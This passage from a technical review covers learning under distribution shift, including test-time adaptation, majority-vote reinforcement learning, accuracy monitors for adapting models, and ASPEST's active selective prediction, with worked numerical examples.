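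Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions on the source distribution, this all-or-nothing decision is no easier to compute than PQ learning, at least in terms of what can be done in polynomial time. If a TDS learner rejects a sample, it has found some difference between source and target inputs. Their method uses that difference to split the inputs into regions and runs the learner again in each. It answers in regions where the learner accepts and abstains in regions that contain almost only target inputs. This turns any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner, so the known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to TDS learning.

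Labels can sometimes remove the obstacle. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for classes defined by a single straight boundary, if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target sample. This requires more than an ordinary labeling budget, because the chosen inputs may be artificial and hard for a person to label.

### Stopping partway through a task

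*Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions, such as self-driving cars. The learner is given an expert's situations and actions in the source environment, but only the situations in the target environment. It must rarely stop in the source environment, and in the target environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy and a small set of others that all match the expert's source actions. It follows the first policy until any of the others would act differently, then stops. If Rejectron were run separately at each step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this by checking the whole series of actions at once. When total cost is bounded and policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend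 on the number of steps.

A symmetry argument shows why a few checking policies are enough. If we draw 19 checking policies and one challenger at random from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the main policy on any given run. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the others at most 5% of the time. A result from game theory extends this bound to every possible challenger, including the expert, if the algorithm chooses the distribution of checking policies well.

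The target recordings have to come from an expert already working in the new environment. This is plausible for driving, where dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering commands, but less plausible for a task that no competent person has yet done in that environment.

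## Self-training and test-time adaptation on target inputs

Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs avoids errors but doesn't teach the model to answer correctly. Self-training is meant to teach it without labels, by training it further on its own predictions for target inputs. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model from unlabeled inputs as they arrive, often by self-training. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and finds that most methods focus on covariate shift.

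Most methods choose a loss L that needs no labels and change the model's parameters θ in small steps of size η:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L on the target inputs)

Each step usually changes g as well as f.

### What the updates minimize

The mildest method has no loss at all. Many image networks rescale each internal feature with a mean and variance from the training data:

normalized feature = γ × (feature − mean) / √variance + β

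Here γ and β are numbers the network learned in training. To adapt the network, the developer replaces the source mean and variance with those of a batch of target inputs. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every photograph, the replacement cancels the change.

The other methods each minimize a loss. In the table, p_c is the model's probability for class c, and ŷ is the pseudo-label.

| Method | Loss for one input |
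|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | −Σ p_c log p_c |
| Hard pseudo-labels | −log p_ŷ |
| Soft pseudo-labels | −Σ q_c log p_c |
| Majority-vote reward | −(probability that a sampled answer equals ŷ) |

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, re-estimates the normalization statistics and then adjusts only the normalization layers' scale and shift parameters, γ and β, to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class.

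A hard pseudo-label is the model's top class, treated as the true label. Developers often use only those where the model's confidence is above 0.9 or 0.95 (Kurbucz, 2026, *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*). A soft pseudo-label is a full set of probabilities q, which must differ from the model's current probabilities p because the gradient is zero when q = p. Soft pseudo-labels often come from a "teacher", such as a running average of earlier versions of the model.

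The majority-vote reward suits language models. The model answers each question many times, and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to give its most common answer, ŷ.

### How confident errors multiply

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second class is correct. A hard pseudo-label would be the first class. The gradient for the raw output of class c is p_c − 1 if c is the pseudo-label and p_c otherwise, so a step of size 1 on the raw outputs changes them by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The probabilities become 74.1%, 18.4% and 7.5%. With τ at 70%, the system would have abstained before the update but gives the wrong answer after it. An entropy step of the same size raises the probability of the wrong class to 67.7%, which is still below τ.

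Real updates change the model's weights, so they also affect similar inputs. If most pseudo-labels are right, the updates can correct some answers while making the model more confident in other errors. In World A of the running example, suppose self-training corrects 30 answers in the low band but also moves 60 questions of one type from the medium band into the high band, and the system gets 24 of those 60 wrong.

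| | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 300 questions, 12 errors | 360 questions, 36 errors |
| Medium band | 400 questions, 80 errors | 340 questions, 56 errors |
| Low band | 300 questions, 150 errors | 300 questions, 120 errors |
| Accuracy over all questions | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Largest coverage at 90% accuracy | 48% | 36% |

Accuracy rises by 3 points, but errors in the high band triple. That band now has exactly 10% error, so answering any medium questions would exceed the error limit. With a perfect ranking, the extra correct answers would have raised the maximum coverage from 84% to 88%, but the ranking has worsened by more than enough to cancel that gain.

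*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) reports a more severe version of this with Tent on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small images in 100 classes with noise, blur and other corruptions. As the type of corruption kept changing, accuracy fell, confidence rose, and the model assigned more and more images to a few classes. On the ten-class version, an accuracy estimate based on softmax scores was off by 6.3 points when Tent adapted to each corruption separately and by 41.1 points when it adapted to 15 corruptions in a row.

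### The threshold after an update

A certificate for τ applies to one model f and one score g. After an update, f gives different answers and g gives different scores, so the certificate no longer applies, because the developer counted errors made by the old system. This is true even if the update improved the model and the target domain stayed the same.

The scale of the scores also drifts. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that Tent tends to lower uncertainty over time because lower uncertainty reduces its loss. A fixed τ then accepts more and more answers. Schirmer and colleagues recompute their thresholds on labeled source examples after each update, which corrects for a change of scale but does not guarantee any error rate in the target domain.

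To get a guarantee, a developer can freeze the model and test τ on a few randomly chosen, labeled target examples. If adaptation has to continue, the developer can rescore the same examples after every update, provided the updates never use them. Each update adds another binomial test, so the tests need a Bonferroni correction for the number of updates.

### Can unlabeled inputs show whether to adapt?

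Adaptation can do harm, so the developer needs to know when to leave the model unchanged. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) studies a selector that uses unlabeled evidence to choose from a fixed list of actions, including keeping the original model. The best action is the one with the lowest expected error on new target inputs.

Their main theorem concerns two worlds that produce the same evidence but have different best actions. If both worlds are equally likely, any selector picks the wrong action at least half the time. The proof is that the selector receives the same evidence in both worlds, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both, and its probabilities of being right in the two worlds sum to at most one. If a wrong choice always adds at least Δ to the error, the average added error is at least Δ/2.

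In one example, three kinds of input make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the target domain. The original model labels only the first kind positive, and the adapted model labels only the second kind positive.

| Share of positives among the three kinds | Error of original model | Error of adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 67.5%, 18.75% | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| 75%, 31.5%, 6.25% | 21.00% | 52.75% |

The two rows have identical inputs, so more unlabeled data would not help. The penalty for a wrong choice is at least 31.25 points, so the average penalty is at least 15.6 points.

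If the evidence differs slightly between the worlds, the selector can do a little better. Its chance of a wrong choice is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence. For example, if the distance is 0.2, the selector chooses wrongly at least 40% of the time.

Jhawar and Wang prove that the evidence determines a best action exactly when some action is best in every world that could have produced that evidence. The developer can therefore choose safely without knowing every action's error rate, or even that of the chosen action.

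#### How large a shift has to be

Jhawar and Wang analyze when adapting helps, using a model with one feature and two equally common classes. The feature follows a normal distribution with mean −μ in one class and +μ in the other, and standard deviation σ in both. The original classifier puts the boundary between the classes at zero. In the target domain, every input shifts by δ. The developer can keep the boundary at zero or move it to the mean of n unlabeled target inputs.

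Keeping the boundary gives an error rate of

½ [Φ(−(μ + δ)/σ) + Φ((δ − μ)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This grows with the size of the shift. Recentering cancels the shift but adds noise, because a sample mean is slightly off. For small deviations, the extra error is proportional to the square of the boundary's distance from its ideal position. That squared distance is δ² if the developer keeps the boundary, and averages (μ² + σ²)/n after recentering. Recentering therefore has the lower error only if the size of δ exceeds about

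√(μ² + σ²) / √n

For μ = 2, σ = 1 and n = 100, this threshold is √5/10, or about 0.22. With no shift, the original classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong. Recentering on 100 inputs gives an error of about 2.5% whatever the shift is. Keeping the original boundary is slightly better for a shift of 0.1, with an error of 2.3%, but its error rises to 3.7% for a shift of 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, recentering would reduce the error for any shift above about 0.022.

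Jhawar and Wang prove that for each sample size there is exactly one shift at which the better action changes. The formula is an approximation for large n.

#### When class frequencies change

The target mean can also move because one class has become more common. If the share of positives is π and neither class has moved, the mean is μ(2π − 1). With μ = 2 and π = 75%, the mean is 1, the same as if every input had moved right by 1.

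| Why the mean moved from 0 to 1 | Error with the boundary at 0 | Error after recentering at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every input moved right by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positives rose from 50% to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

When positives become more common, the classifier should predict positive on weaker evidence, so the ideal boundary moves left, to −0.27. Recentering moves the classifier's actual boundary right, and it then misses 16% of positives.

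A developer who looks only at the mean can't choose between the two actions. But the full distributions differ, because the change in class frequencies makes one hump three times as large as the other. Better use of the unlabeled data could therefore resolve the ambiguity, unlike in the two-world example. Re-estimating a network's normalization statistics carries a similar risk, because the mean of a feature depends on which classes are in the batch.

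#### The same images in a different order

Jhawar and Wang then tested five actions on real images: keeping the original model, re-estimating its normalization statistics, Tent, and the more recent methods DeYO and ROID. On CIFAR-100-C, they combined 15 corruptions, three severities, five ways of delivering the images and three random seeds, for 675 settings. On DomainNet-126, which includes photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, they used 90 settings with 2,000 images each.

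Keeping the original model was best in 339 of the CIFAR settings, ROID in 277, and Tent in 34. On DomainNet, ROID was best 48 times and keeping the original model 41 times.

Some settings came in pairs with the same images, in random order in one and in a correlated sequence in the other. The best action differed within 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR and 33 of 36 on DomainNet. Order affects the result because most of these methods learn from small batches and carry their changes forward. A selector that ignores order has the same evidence for both settings in a pair.

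The table shows how much error the chosen action added, compared with the best one, and how often the selector found the best action.

| Evidence for the choice | CIFAR-100-C: added error | CIFAR-100-C: best action found | DomainNet-126: added error | DomainNet-126: best action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always keep the model) | 4.98 points | 50.2% | 1.93 points | 45.6% |
| Statistics that ignore order | 1.25 points | 65.0% | 1.93 points | 45.6% |
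| Statistics that include changes over time | 0.31 points | 76.6% | 0.03 points | 93.3% |

On DomainNet, 11 numbers describing how the original model's outputs changed from batch to batch worked as well as almost 3,000. But this problem was easy because keeping the original model was best in all 36 correlated settings and ROID was best in most of the others, so the selector mainly had to recognize a correlated sequence. When Jhawar and Wang randomized the delivery of the CIFAR images, their selector lost its advantage, adding 0.34 points of error compared with 0.21 for an existing selector that ignores order.

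These results are for error over all inputs, so choosing the action with the highest coverage at a fixed error could be harder than they suggest.

### Checking an adapting model

AETTA estimates a model's accuracy during adaptation without source data or labels. For each new batch, it compares the model's answers with those it gives when dropout switches off random units. The share of answers that change is called the disagreement. Lee and colleagues prove that the disagreement equals the error rate on average if the dropout versions behave like independently trained models and the share of models that choose a class equals the chance that the class is correct.

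An overconfident model breaks the calibration assumption because it can repeat the same wrong answer however many units are off. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its value when all classes are equally common. If E is half of E_max, AETTA multiplies the disagreement by 8, so 10% becomes 80%. This would catch a collapsing model, but it could also raise a false alarm when a batch really contains only a few classes.

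Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on corrupted images. When each method adapted to one corruption at a time, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 6.4, 19.9 and 15.5 for the next-best estimator on each dataset. AETTA did badly in some cases, with an error of 20.2 points for one adaptation method on CIFAR-100-C. Resetting the model whenever its estimated accuracy fell raised its actual accuracy by 11.7 points.

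These estimates measure accuracy over all inputs. The disagreement would be a less reliable guide to accuracy on accepted answers alone, because dropout is least likely to change a confident error.

#### An alarm with a limited false-alarm rate

Schirmer and colleagues want an alarm to go off when the running average of the error exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. Their method flags inputs on which the model is uncertain. In the target domain,

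error = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

A developer without labels can measure only the share flagged. The method assumes that the share flagged but right is no larger than the same share in the source domain plus the share of target inputs that are wrong but not flagged. For error rates, their bound then simplifies to

target error ≥ share of target inputs flagged − share of source inputs flagged but right

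In the running example, the method would flag the low band, which holds 20% of source questions. Half of these are answered correctly, which is 10% of all source questions. In the target domain the method flags 30% of questions, so the error must be at least 30 − 10 = 20%. The assumption holds in both worlds. But with a source error of 18% and a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm requires a bound above 23%. The method therefore raises no alarm in either world, although the true error is 24.2% in World A and 34.5% in World B. A score with more than three values might give a tighter bound.

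The full method subtracts an allowance for sampling error that is valid at every point in the stream. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level (20% in the experiments). The method also needs labeled source examples (1,000 in the experiments) to reset the flagging threshold after each update.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent and three other methods. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On images with heavy noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. The researchers also ran Tent with too large a step size, which made the model give every image the same label, and the monitor detected this collapse. It failed on severe shifts for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because those methods made the uncertainty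 scores too similar. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype improved the bound.

The assumption held in nearly all their tests of adapting models, apart from slight violations early in some streams, but a developer can verify it only with target labels. Even if it holds, the absence of an alarm does not mean that the system is safe, because the method gives only a lower bound on the error. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an upper bound on selective error that is valid throughout a stream, but the bound requires labeled examples.

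### Reading comprehension

Adaptation work on question answering began with models that find answers in a passage. *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2023) reports that adaptation from test inputs alone was first tested on this task in 2022. That work used a teacher model to improve the pseudo-labels for a student model. The 2023 paper also warns that poor pseudo-labels and forgetting can make adapted models worse. *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested adaptation on questions from several English sources, questions in other languages, and questions with simulated input errors.

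In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) tried to raise coverage without adapting to the target domain. They trained a very small model on SQuAD, along with a second model that rechecks the top ten answers whenever the first one abstains. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, this raised coverage from 64.8% to 73.6% at one threshold. The error at the new coverage was 61.9%, compared with 63.0% if they had lowered the threshold to reach the same coverage. Neither system would be usable with a 10% error limit, but comparing error at equal coverage is the right way to test whether a method improves the ranking.

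### Rewarding a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies the majority-vote reward to unlabeled questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers per problem for the vote. Average accuracy rose from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

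Most of the gain came from problems that the models could already solve some of the time. Lin and colleagues followed individual problems and found that only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse at 21.6% that they could solve at first. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems. Among problems that the models ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training.

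Taking more samples does not correct a majority-vote pseudo-label when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this error from sampling error, in which the majority of a small sample may differ from the model's most likely answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time. The majority is wrong in 21% of votes with 15 samples and about 5% with 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in 79% and 95% of votes. More samples then produce the wrong pseudo-label more consistently, and without outside information it looks as reliable as a correct one.

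This is a particular problem for selective prediction, because the share of samples that agree is one of the best confidence scores for language models. For example, suppose a model answers four questions with two possible answers each. It gets three of them right 80% of the time and the fourth 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 70%. The majority answer has 80% of the votes on the first three questions and 60% on the fourth. With τ at 70%, the system answers three questions, all correctly. If training continues until every vote is unanimous, accuracy rises to 75%, but all four answers then have 100% of the votes. No threshold on the vote share can separate the wrong answer from the other three, so coverage at a 10% error limit falls from 75% to zero.

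Several methods try to reduce the damage. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights answers by the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. Lin and colleagues track how often the winning answer changes. While it is unstable, they reduce its reward and give a small reward to other common answers. They also skip many updates on problems where one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. In their comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 45.5% with their method, 42.0% with confidence weighting and 42.3% with ordinary TTRL. For Llama, confidence weighting was slightly better than their method (29.6% versus 29.2%). They also report that the share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

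These experiments measured accuracy but not calibration or coverage at a fixed error. The higher accuracy would raise the maximum possible coverage, but it is unknown how much of that increase a real confidence score could achieve.

### Adapting to retrieved passages

Many question-answering systems first retrieve relevant documents and then have a language model answer from them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use those documents as training data. Their method, TTARAG, splits each retrieved passage in two and trains the model to predict the second part from the first part and the question:

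loss = −Σ log P(second part | first part, question)

The method trains the model on three passages, has it answer the question, and resets it to its original parameters before the next question. Because the model learns from human-written text rather than its own answers, the loss does not directly reward it for repeating a mistake.

Adaptation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 29.8% to 31.9% on CRAG, a set of questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics. The gains were much larger on medical questions, from 55.6% to 75.0% on BioASQ and from 46.6% to 57.4% on PubMedQA. Some of this may reflect better-formed answers rather than better use of the passages, since an older model, ChatGLM-3-6B, scored 19.8% on PubMedQA before adaptation, below the 33% or so expected from guessing among yes, no and maybe. Adapting to three passages raised the time per question on CRAG from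 0.36 to 2.45 seconds.

Sun and colleagues did not measure calibration or coverage. But TTARAG is easier to certify than a model that keeps its updates, because it resets the model between questions, so each answer depends only on the question and its retrieved passages. As long as the document collection stays the same, retrieving, adapting and answering together form a fixed procedure. The ordinary binomial test therefore applies to τ, and its result remains valid for later questions even though the model's parameters change for each one.

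## Choosing which target examples to label for training

A developer can use a small labeling budget to train the model as well as to choose τ. Training on true labels can correct confident errors that self-training would reinforce, but how much it helps depends on which target inputs the developer labels.

Chen and colleagues call this problem active selective prediction. The developer has a source-trained model f, its training data, a batch of n unlabeled target inputs and a budget of M labels. The developer picks M inputs from the batch, gets them labeled, updates f and the selection function g, and lets the system answer or abstain on the other n − M inputs. Active learning updates only f and has it answer every input.

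Improving f alone may not help a system that has to meet an error limit. In World B of the running example, suppose the developer labels 100 questions from the low band, and training teaches the system to answer the other 200 in that band correctly. Accuracy over the 900 unlabeled questions rises from 68.3% to 81.7%, which is a good result for active learning. But if those 200 answers keep their low scores, coverage at a 10% error limit is still zero, because 15% of the answers in the high band are still wrong. If their scores rise into the high band, 91% of the answers in that band are correct, and the system can answer 525 of the 900 questions (58%).

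### Rules for picking inputs

An acquisition rule decides which inputs to label. Chen and colleagues compare these:

| Rule | Inputs it picks |
|---|---|
| Uniform | A random sample |
| Confidence | Lowest top probability |
| Entropy | Highest −Σ p_c log p_c |
| Margin | Smallest gap between the two highest probabilities |
| Average KL divergence | Greatest disagreement between the members of an ensemble and their average |
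| k-center greedy | Far from the inputs already picked, so that the sample is diverse |
| CLUE and BADGE | Both uncertain and diverse |

The uncertainty rules can select different examples. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% on one input, and 45%, 28% and 27% on another. The margin rule selects the first input because its top two classes are nearly tied, while the confidence and entropy rules select the second.

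All of these uncertainty rules can leave confident errors uncorrected. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a straight boundary, where the model's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. Labeling uncertain inputs corrects the boundary near those inputs. A cluster of inputs far on the wrong side gets no labels, so the model can keep misclassifying it with high confidence. Labeling a diverse set of inputs is more likely to reach such a cluster, but it puts few labels near the boundary. The boundary is then only roughly correct, so the model makes more errors and is unsure of more answers.

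They found both problems when they moved a digit classifier from MNIST (handwritten digits) to SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 100 target labels. The table shows results for a single network with each rule, and for their method, ASPEST, which uses five networks.

| Method | Accuracy over all unlabeled images | Errors made with full confidence | AUACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 45.3% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
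| Entropy | 45.8% | 36.8% | 65.9% |
| Margin | 58.1% | 13.2% | 76.8% |
| k-center greedy | 32.7% | 0.04% | 48.8% |
| CLUE | 55.2% | 9.5% | 73.2% |
| BADGE | 56.6% | 8.4% | 76.1% |
| ASPEST | 71.8% | 0.1% | 88.8% |

Labeling randomly chosen examples gave a single network an AUACC of 74.1%, better than four of the six selection rules. At 90% accuracy, the network covered no examples with random selection or with any of the uncertainty or mixed rules. K-center greedy gave the lowest accuracy of all, but the network covered 2.5% of examples with it because few of its errors had top scores.

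Uncertainty rules can also waste labels on inputs so ambiguous that even a perfect model could do little better than guess. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an efficient active-learning algorithm that can avoid this by abstaining, which it does only where the true label is close to a coin flip. To come within ε of the best possible error, it needs a number of labels that grows with a power of log(1/ε), which is exponentially fewer than active learning needs without abstention. This saving depends on penalizing an abstention slightly less than a random guess, and a developer who can cheaply send hard cases to a person may value abstention differently. The result also isn't specific to a change of domain.

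### How ASPEST works

ASPEST picks uncertain inputs by their margin and tries to prevent overconfidence in two other ways. It averages the predictions of many versions of the model, and it trains the model on those averages. The steps, with Chen and colleagues' default settings, are:

1. Make five copies of the source model. Train each for another 1,000 steps on the source data, with different random choices such as the order of the examples. Every 200 steps, record each copy's class probabilities for all target inputs.
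2. Average the recorded probabilities. If P(i, c) is the average for class c on input i after N recordings, a new recording f(x_i, c) changes it to

   P(i, c) ← [N × P(i, c) + f(x_i, c)] / (N + 1)

3. Buy labels for the M/10 unlabeled inputs with the smallest margin:

   margin of input i = highest P(i, c) − second-highest P(i, c)

4. Clear the average. Train each copy on all target labels bought so far, together with the source data, to minimize

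   loss on target labels + λ × loss on source labels, with λ = 1

   Add each copy's predictions to a new average every five passes through the target labels.
5. Find the target inputs whose highest average probability is at least 0.9 but below 1. Take a random sample of them, no larger than a tenth of the whole batch, and use the averages as soft pseudo-labels. Train each copy for 20 passes to minimize

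   Σ P(i, c) log[P(i, c) / f(x_i, c)] + λ × loss on source labels

   Keep adding predictions to the average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten rounds of labeling.

The final answer f(x_i) is the class with the highest average probability, and the score g(x_i) is that probability.

Averaging confidence across training checkpoints helps because a network grows more confident in both its right and its wrong answers as it trains on a small set of labels. Suppose its confidence in a wrong answer is 60%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 99% at five successive checkpoints, and its confidence in a right answer is 95%, 98%, 99%, 99% and 99%. The two answers have the same confidence at the last checkpoint, but their averages are 86.6% and 98%, so a threshold of 90% separates them.

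The soft pseudo-labels pull the networks toward the average. If a network assigns its answer a probability of 99% and the average is 92%, the gradient for that answer's raw output is 0.99 − 0.92 = 0.07, and a training step lowers the output. With a hard pseudo-label, the gradient would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the step would make the network even more confident. Soft pseudo-labels only help with overconfidence. If the average favors the wrong class, they still train the networks toward the wrong answer.

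ASPEST leaves out inputs with an average of exactly 1 because training on them can't change the networks much and may do harm. Including them lowered AUACC on SVHN from 88.8% to 87.0% with 100 labels, but made no difference with 500.

The method needs the whole batch in advance. It stores the predictions for that batch and doesn't need to keep the networks that made them, which saves storage. But a developer who wants to answer new inputs later would have to save the networks too.

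### From handwritten digits to house numbers

With no target labels, the source-trained network classified 24.7% of the SVHN images correctly and could answer only 0.1% of them at 90% accuracy. With 1,000 labels, ASPEST raised the share answered at 90% accuracy to 94.9%.

For this comparison, Chen and colleagues count the labeled images as unanswered, so that a method can't improve its coverage just by having people label more of the batch. Among the unlabeled images alone, coverage was 98.7%. The two figures are related by

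98.7% × (1 − 1,000/26,032) = 94.9%

People therefore handle 5.1% of the images in total: the 1,000 they label and about 325 on which the system abstains.

The gain comes mainly from a better f. Accuracy over all the unlabeled images rose to 89.2%, so a perfect ranking would allow 99.1% coverage, and actual coverage was 98.7%. When a model's accuracy is this close to the required level, the system can reach that level by withholding only a few errors.

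Chen and colleagues also point out that ordinary active learning missed the 90% target with the same budget, reaching at most 82.3% accuracy, but this was when the model had to answer every image. Their other results show that the same network, trained on labels chosen by margin, could answer 82.2% of the unlabeled images at 90% accuracy if it was allowed to abstain. With 1,000 random labels it could answer 75.6%, so most of the rise from 0.1% comes from having 1,000 target labels rather than from how they were chosen.

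### What labels, ensembles and selection contribute

The next table separates these effects on six target datasets. Columns that include labels use 500 of them. Each entry is the coverage at the required accuracy among unlabeled inputs, averaged over three runs. CINIC-10 adds ImageNet pictures to the classes of CIFAR-10. FMoW has satellite images from later years than the source data. The Amazon task is to predict the star ratings of reviews by new customers. The DomainNet test moves from photographs to clip art. Otto is a table of product features, and its target set contains products that an outlier detector picked out.

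| Target data and required accuracy | One network, no labels | Five networks, no labels | Five networks, random labels | Five networks, margin rule | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 69.0% | 77.8% | 89.2% |
| CINIC-10, 90% | 57.4% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| FMoW, 70% | 32.4% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 46.4% | 53.1% |
| Amazon reviews, 80% | 26.8% | 35.8% | 34.4% | 33.4% | 38.4% |
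| DomainNet clip art, 80% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Otto, 80% | 62.9% | 67.7% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

ASPEST had the highest coverage on every dataset. Chen and colleagues tested 14 combinations of other methods, and the best of them reached 32.2% on clip art, 35.1% on Amazon reviews and 75.9% on Otto. On clip art, using five networks raised coverage by 4.7 points, labeling randomly chosen examples added 4.7, choosing the examples by margin added 1.0, and the remaining parts of ASPEST added 5.6. Adding the parts in a different order could change these gains, and the comparison lacks a version of ASPEST trained on randomly chosen labeled examples.

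On Amazon reviews, adding labels for randomly chosen examples did not improve the ensemble's coverage, which was 35.8% without them and 34.4% with them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. For a single network, the labels reduced coverage from 26.8% to 13.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points between runs. Comparing ASPEST only with other methods that use target labels would have left out its closest competitor here, an ensemble with no labels.

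Labeling also does not always reduce the total work for people. On Otto, 500 labels are 4% of the batch. If we count the labeled products as unanswered, the ensemble with random labels covers 67.9% of the batch, compared with 67.7% with no labels. ASPEST covers 74.7%, so labeling does reduce the total work in that case. On Amazon reviews, the same calculation gives ASPEST 37.6%, only 1.8 points more than the ensemble with no labels.

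#### Removing hard inputs from the test

The margin rule appears much more valuable at larger budgets. With 2,000 labeled examples from Otto, the ensemble's coverage was 92.5% when the margin rule chose the examples and 75.6% when they were chosen at random, though much of this difference could arise even if the rule did not improve training.

The 2,000 labels cover 16% of the batch, and Chen and colleagues exclude them from coverage. Random labels remove easy and hard products alike. The margin rule mostly removes products on which the system would have abstained. Suppose we take the ensemble trained on random labels and remove 2,000 of the products on which it abstains. If it would answer 75.6% of all 12,376 products, it still answers about 9,354, but now out of 10,376:

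0.756 × 12,376 / 10,376 = 90.1%

So the removal could account for up to 14.6 of the 16.9 points. The same calculation for the other large gains gives:

| Target data and budget | Random labels | Random labels, after removing hard inputs | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, 2,000 labels | 75.6% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| FMoW, 2,000 labels | 61.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 83.7% | 87.0% | 92.8% |

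On SVHN, the chosen labels must also have trained the networks better, but this extra benefit may be small on the other two datasets.

The saving is real for a fixed batch, because a person has to deal with the hard products anyway and labeling them for training adds little work. But new inputs would include hard ones again, so the saving doesn't extend to them. This problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison between ASPEST and the margin rule, because both label inputs with small margins.

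#### Self-training and repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of ASPEST one at a time. The table shows AUACC.

| Method | SVHN, 100 labels | SVHN, 500 labels | Clip art, 500 labels | Clip art, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, margin rule | 78.6% | 94.3% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| With averaging over time only | 78.1% | 94.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| With self-training only | 83.8% | 96.5% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
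| ASPEST, with both | 88.8% | 96.6% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

On SVHN, averaging over time helped only when combined with self-training, and only with the smaller budget. On clip art, averaging and self-training each helped on their own. Training on the target labels without the source data lowered ASPEST's AUACC by 4.4 points on SVHN with 100 labels and by 3.0 points on clip art with 500.

It is less certain that self-training improves the ranking. To test this, Chen and colleagues collected 100 labels in a single round and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one before and after self-training. The rate rose from 73.9% to 74.3% on SVHN and from 67.4% to 67.9% on Amazon reviews. They describe the improvement as significant, but it is only about half a point in both cases. The much larger gains over ten rounds probably come mainly from higher accuracy, since each round starts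 with better networks and produces better pseudo-labels.

ASPEST depends heavily on having several rounds when the source model is weak. With 100 labels on SVHN, its AUACC was 62.5% when all the labels were requested at once, 75.1% in two rounds, 88.8% in ten and 91.3% in twenty. With a single round, the plain ensemble with the margin rule did better, at 69.9%. The source model gets three-quarters of the images wrong, so it is poor at selecting which ones to label. Its accuracy was still 24.9% after the first ten labels, but reached 56.8% after 50 and 71.1% after 100. On clip art, the number of rounds made little difference. A developer with a weak source model who sends all the examples to an outside labeling service at once should not expect the ten-round results.

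Adding domain-adversarial training had mixed effects. On SVHN, it raised ASPEST's coverage from 89.2% to 91.6% with 500 labels but lowered it from 52.1% to 37.9% with 100 labels.

All these coverages use an oracle threshold. Chen and colleagues also assume that people label every example correctly, though they warn that wrong or biased labels could affect both the model's answers and its decisions to abstain. This assumption is strong for the margin rule, because inputs that confuse the model may also be hard for people to label.

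### Buying labels during a stream

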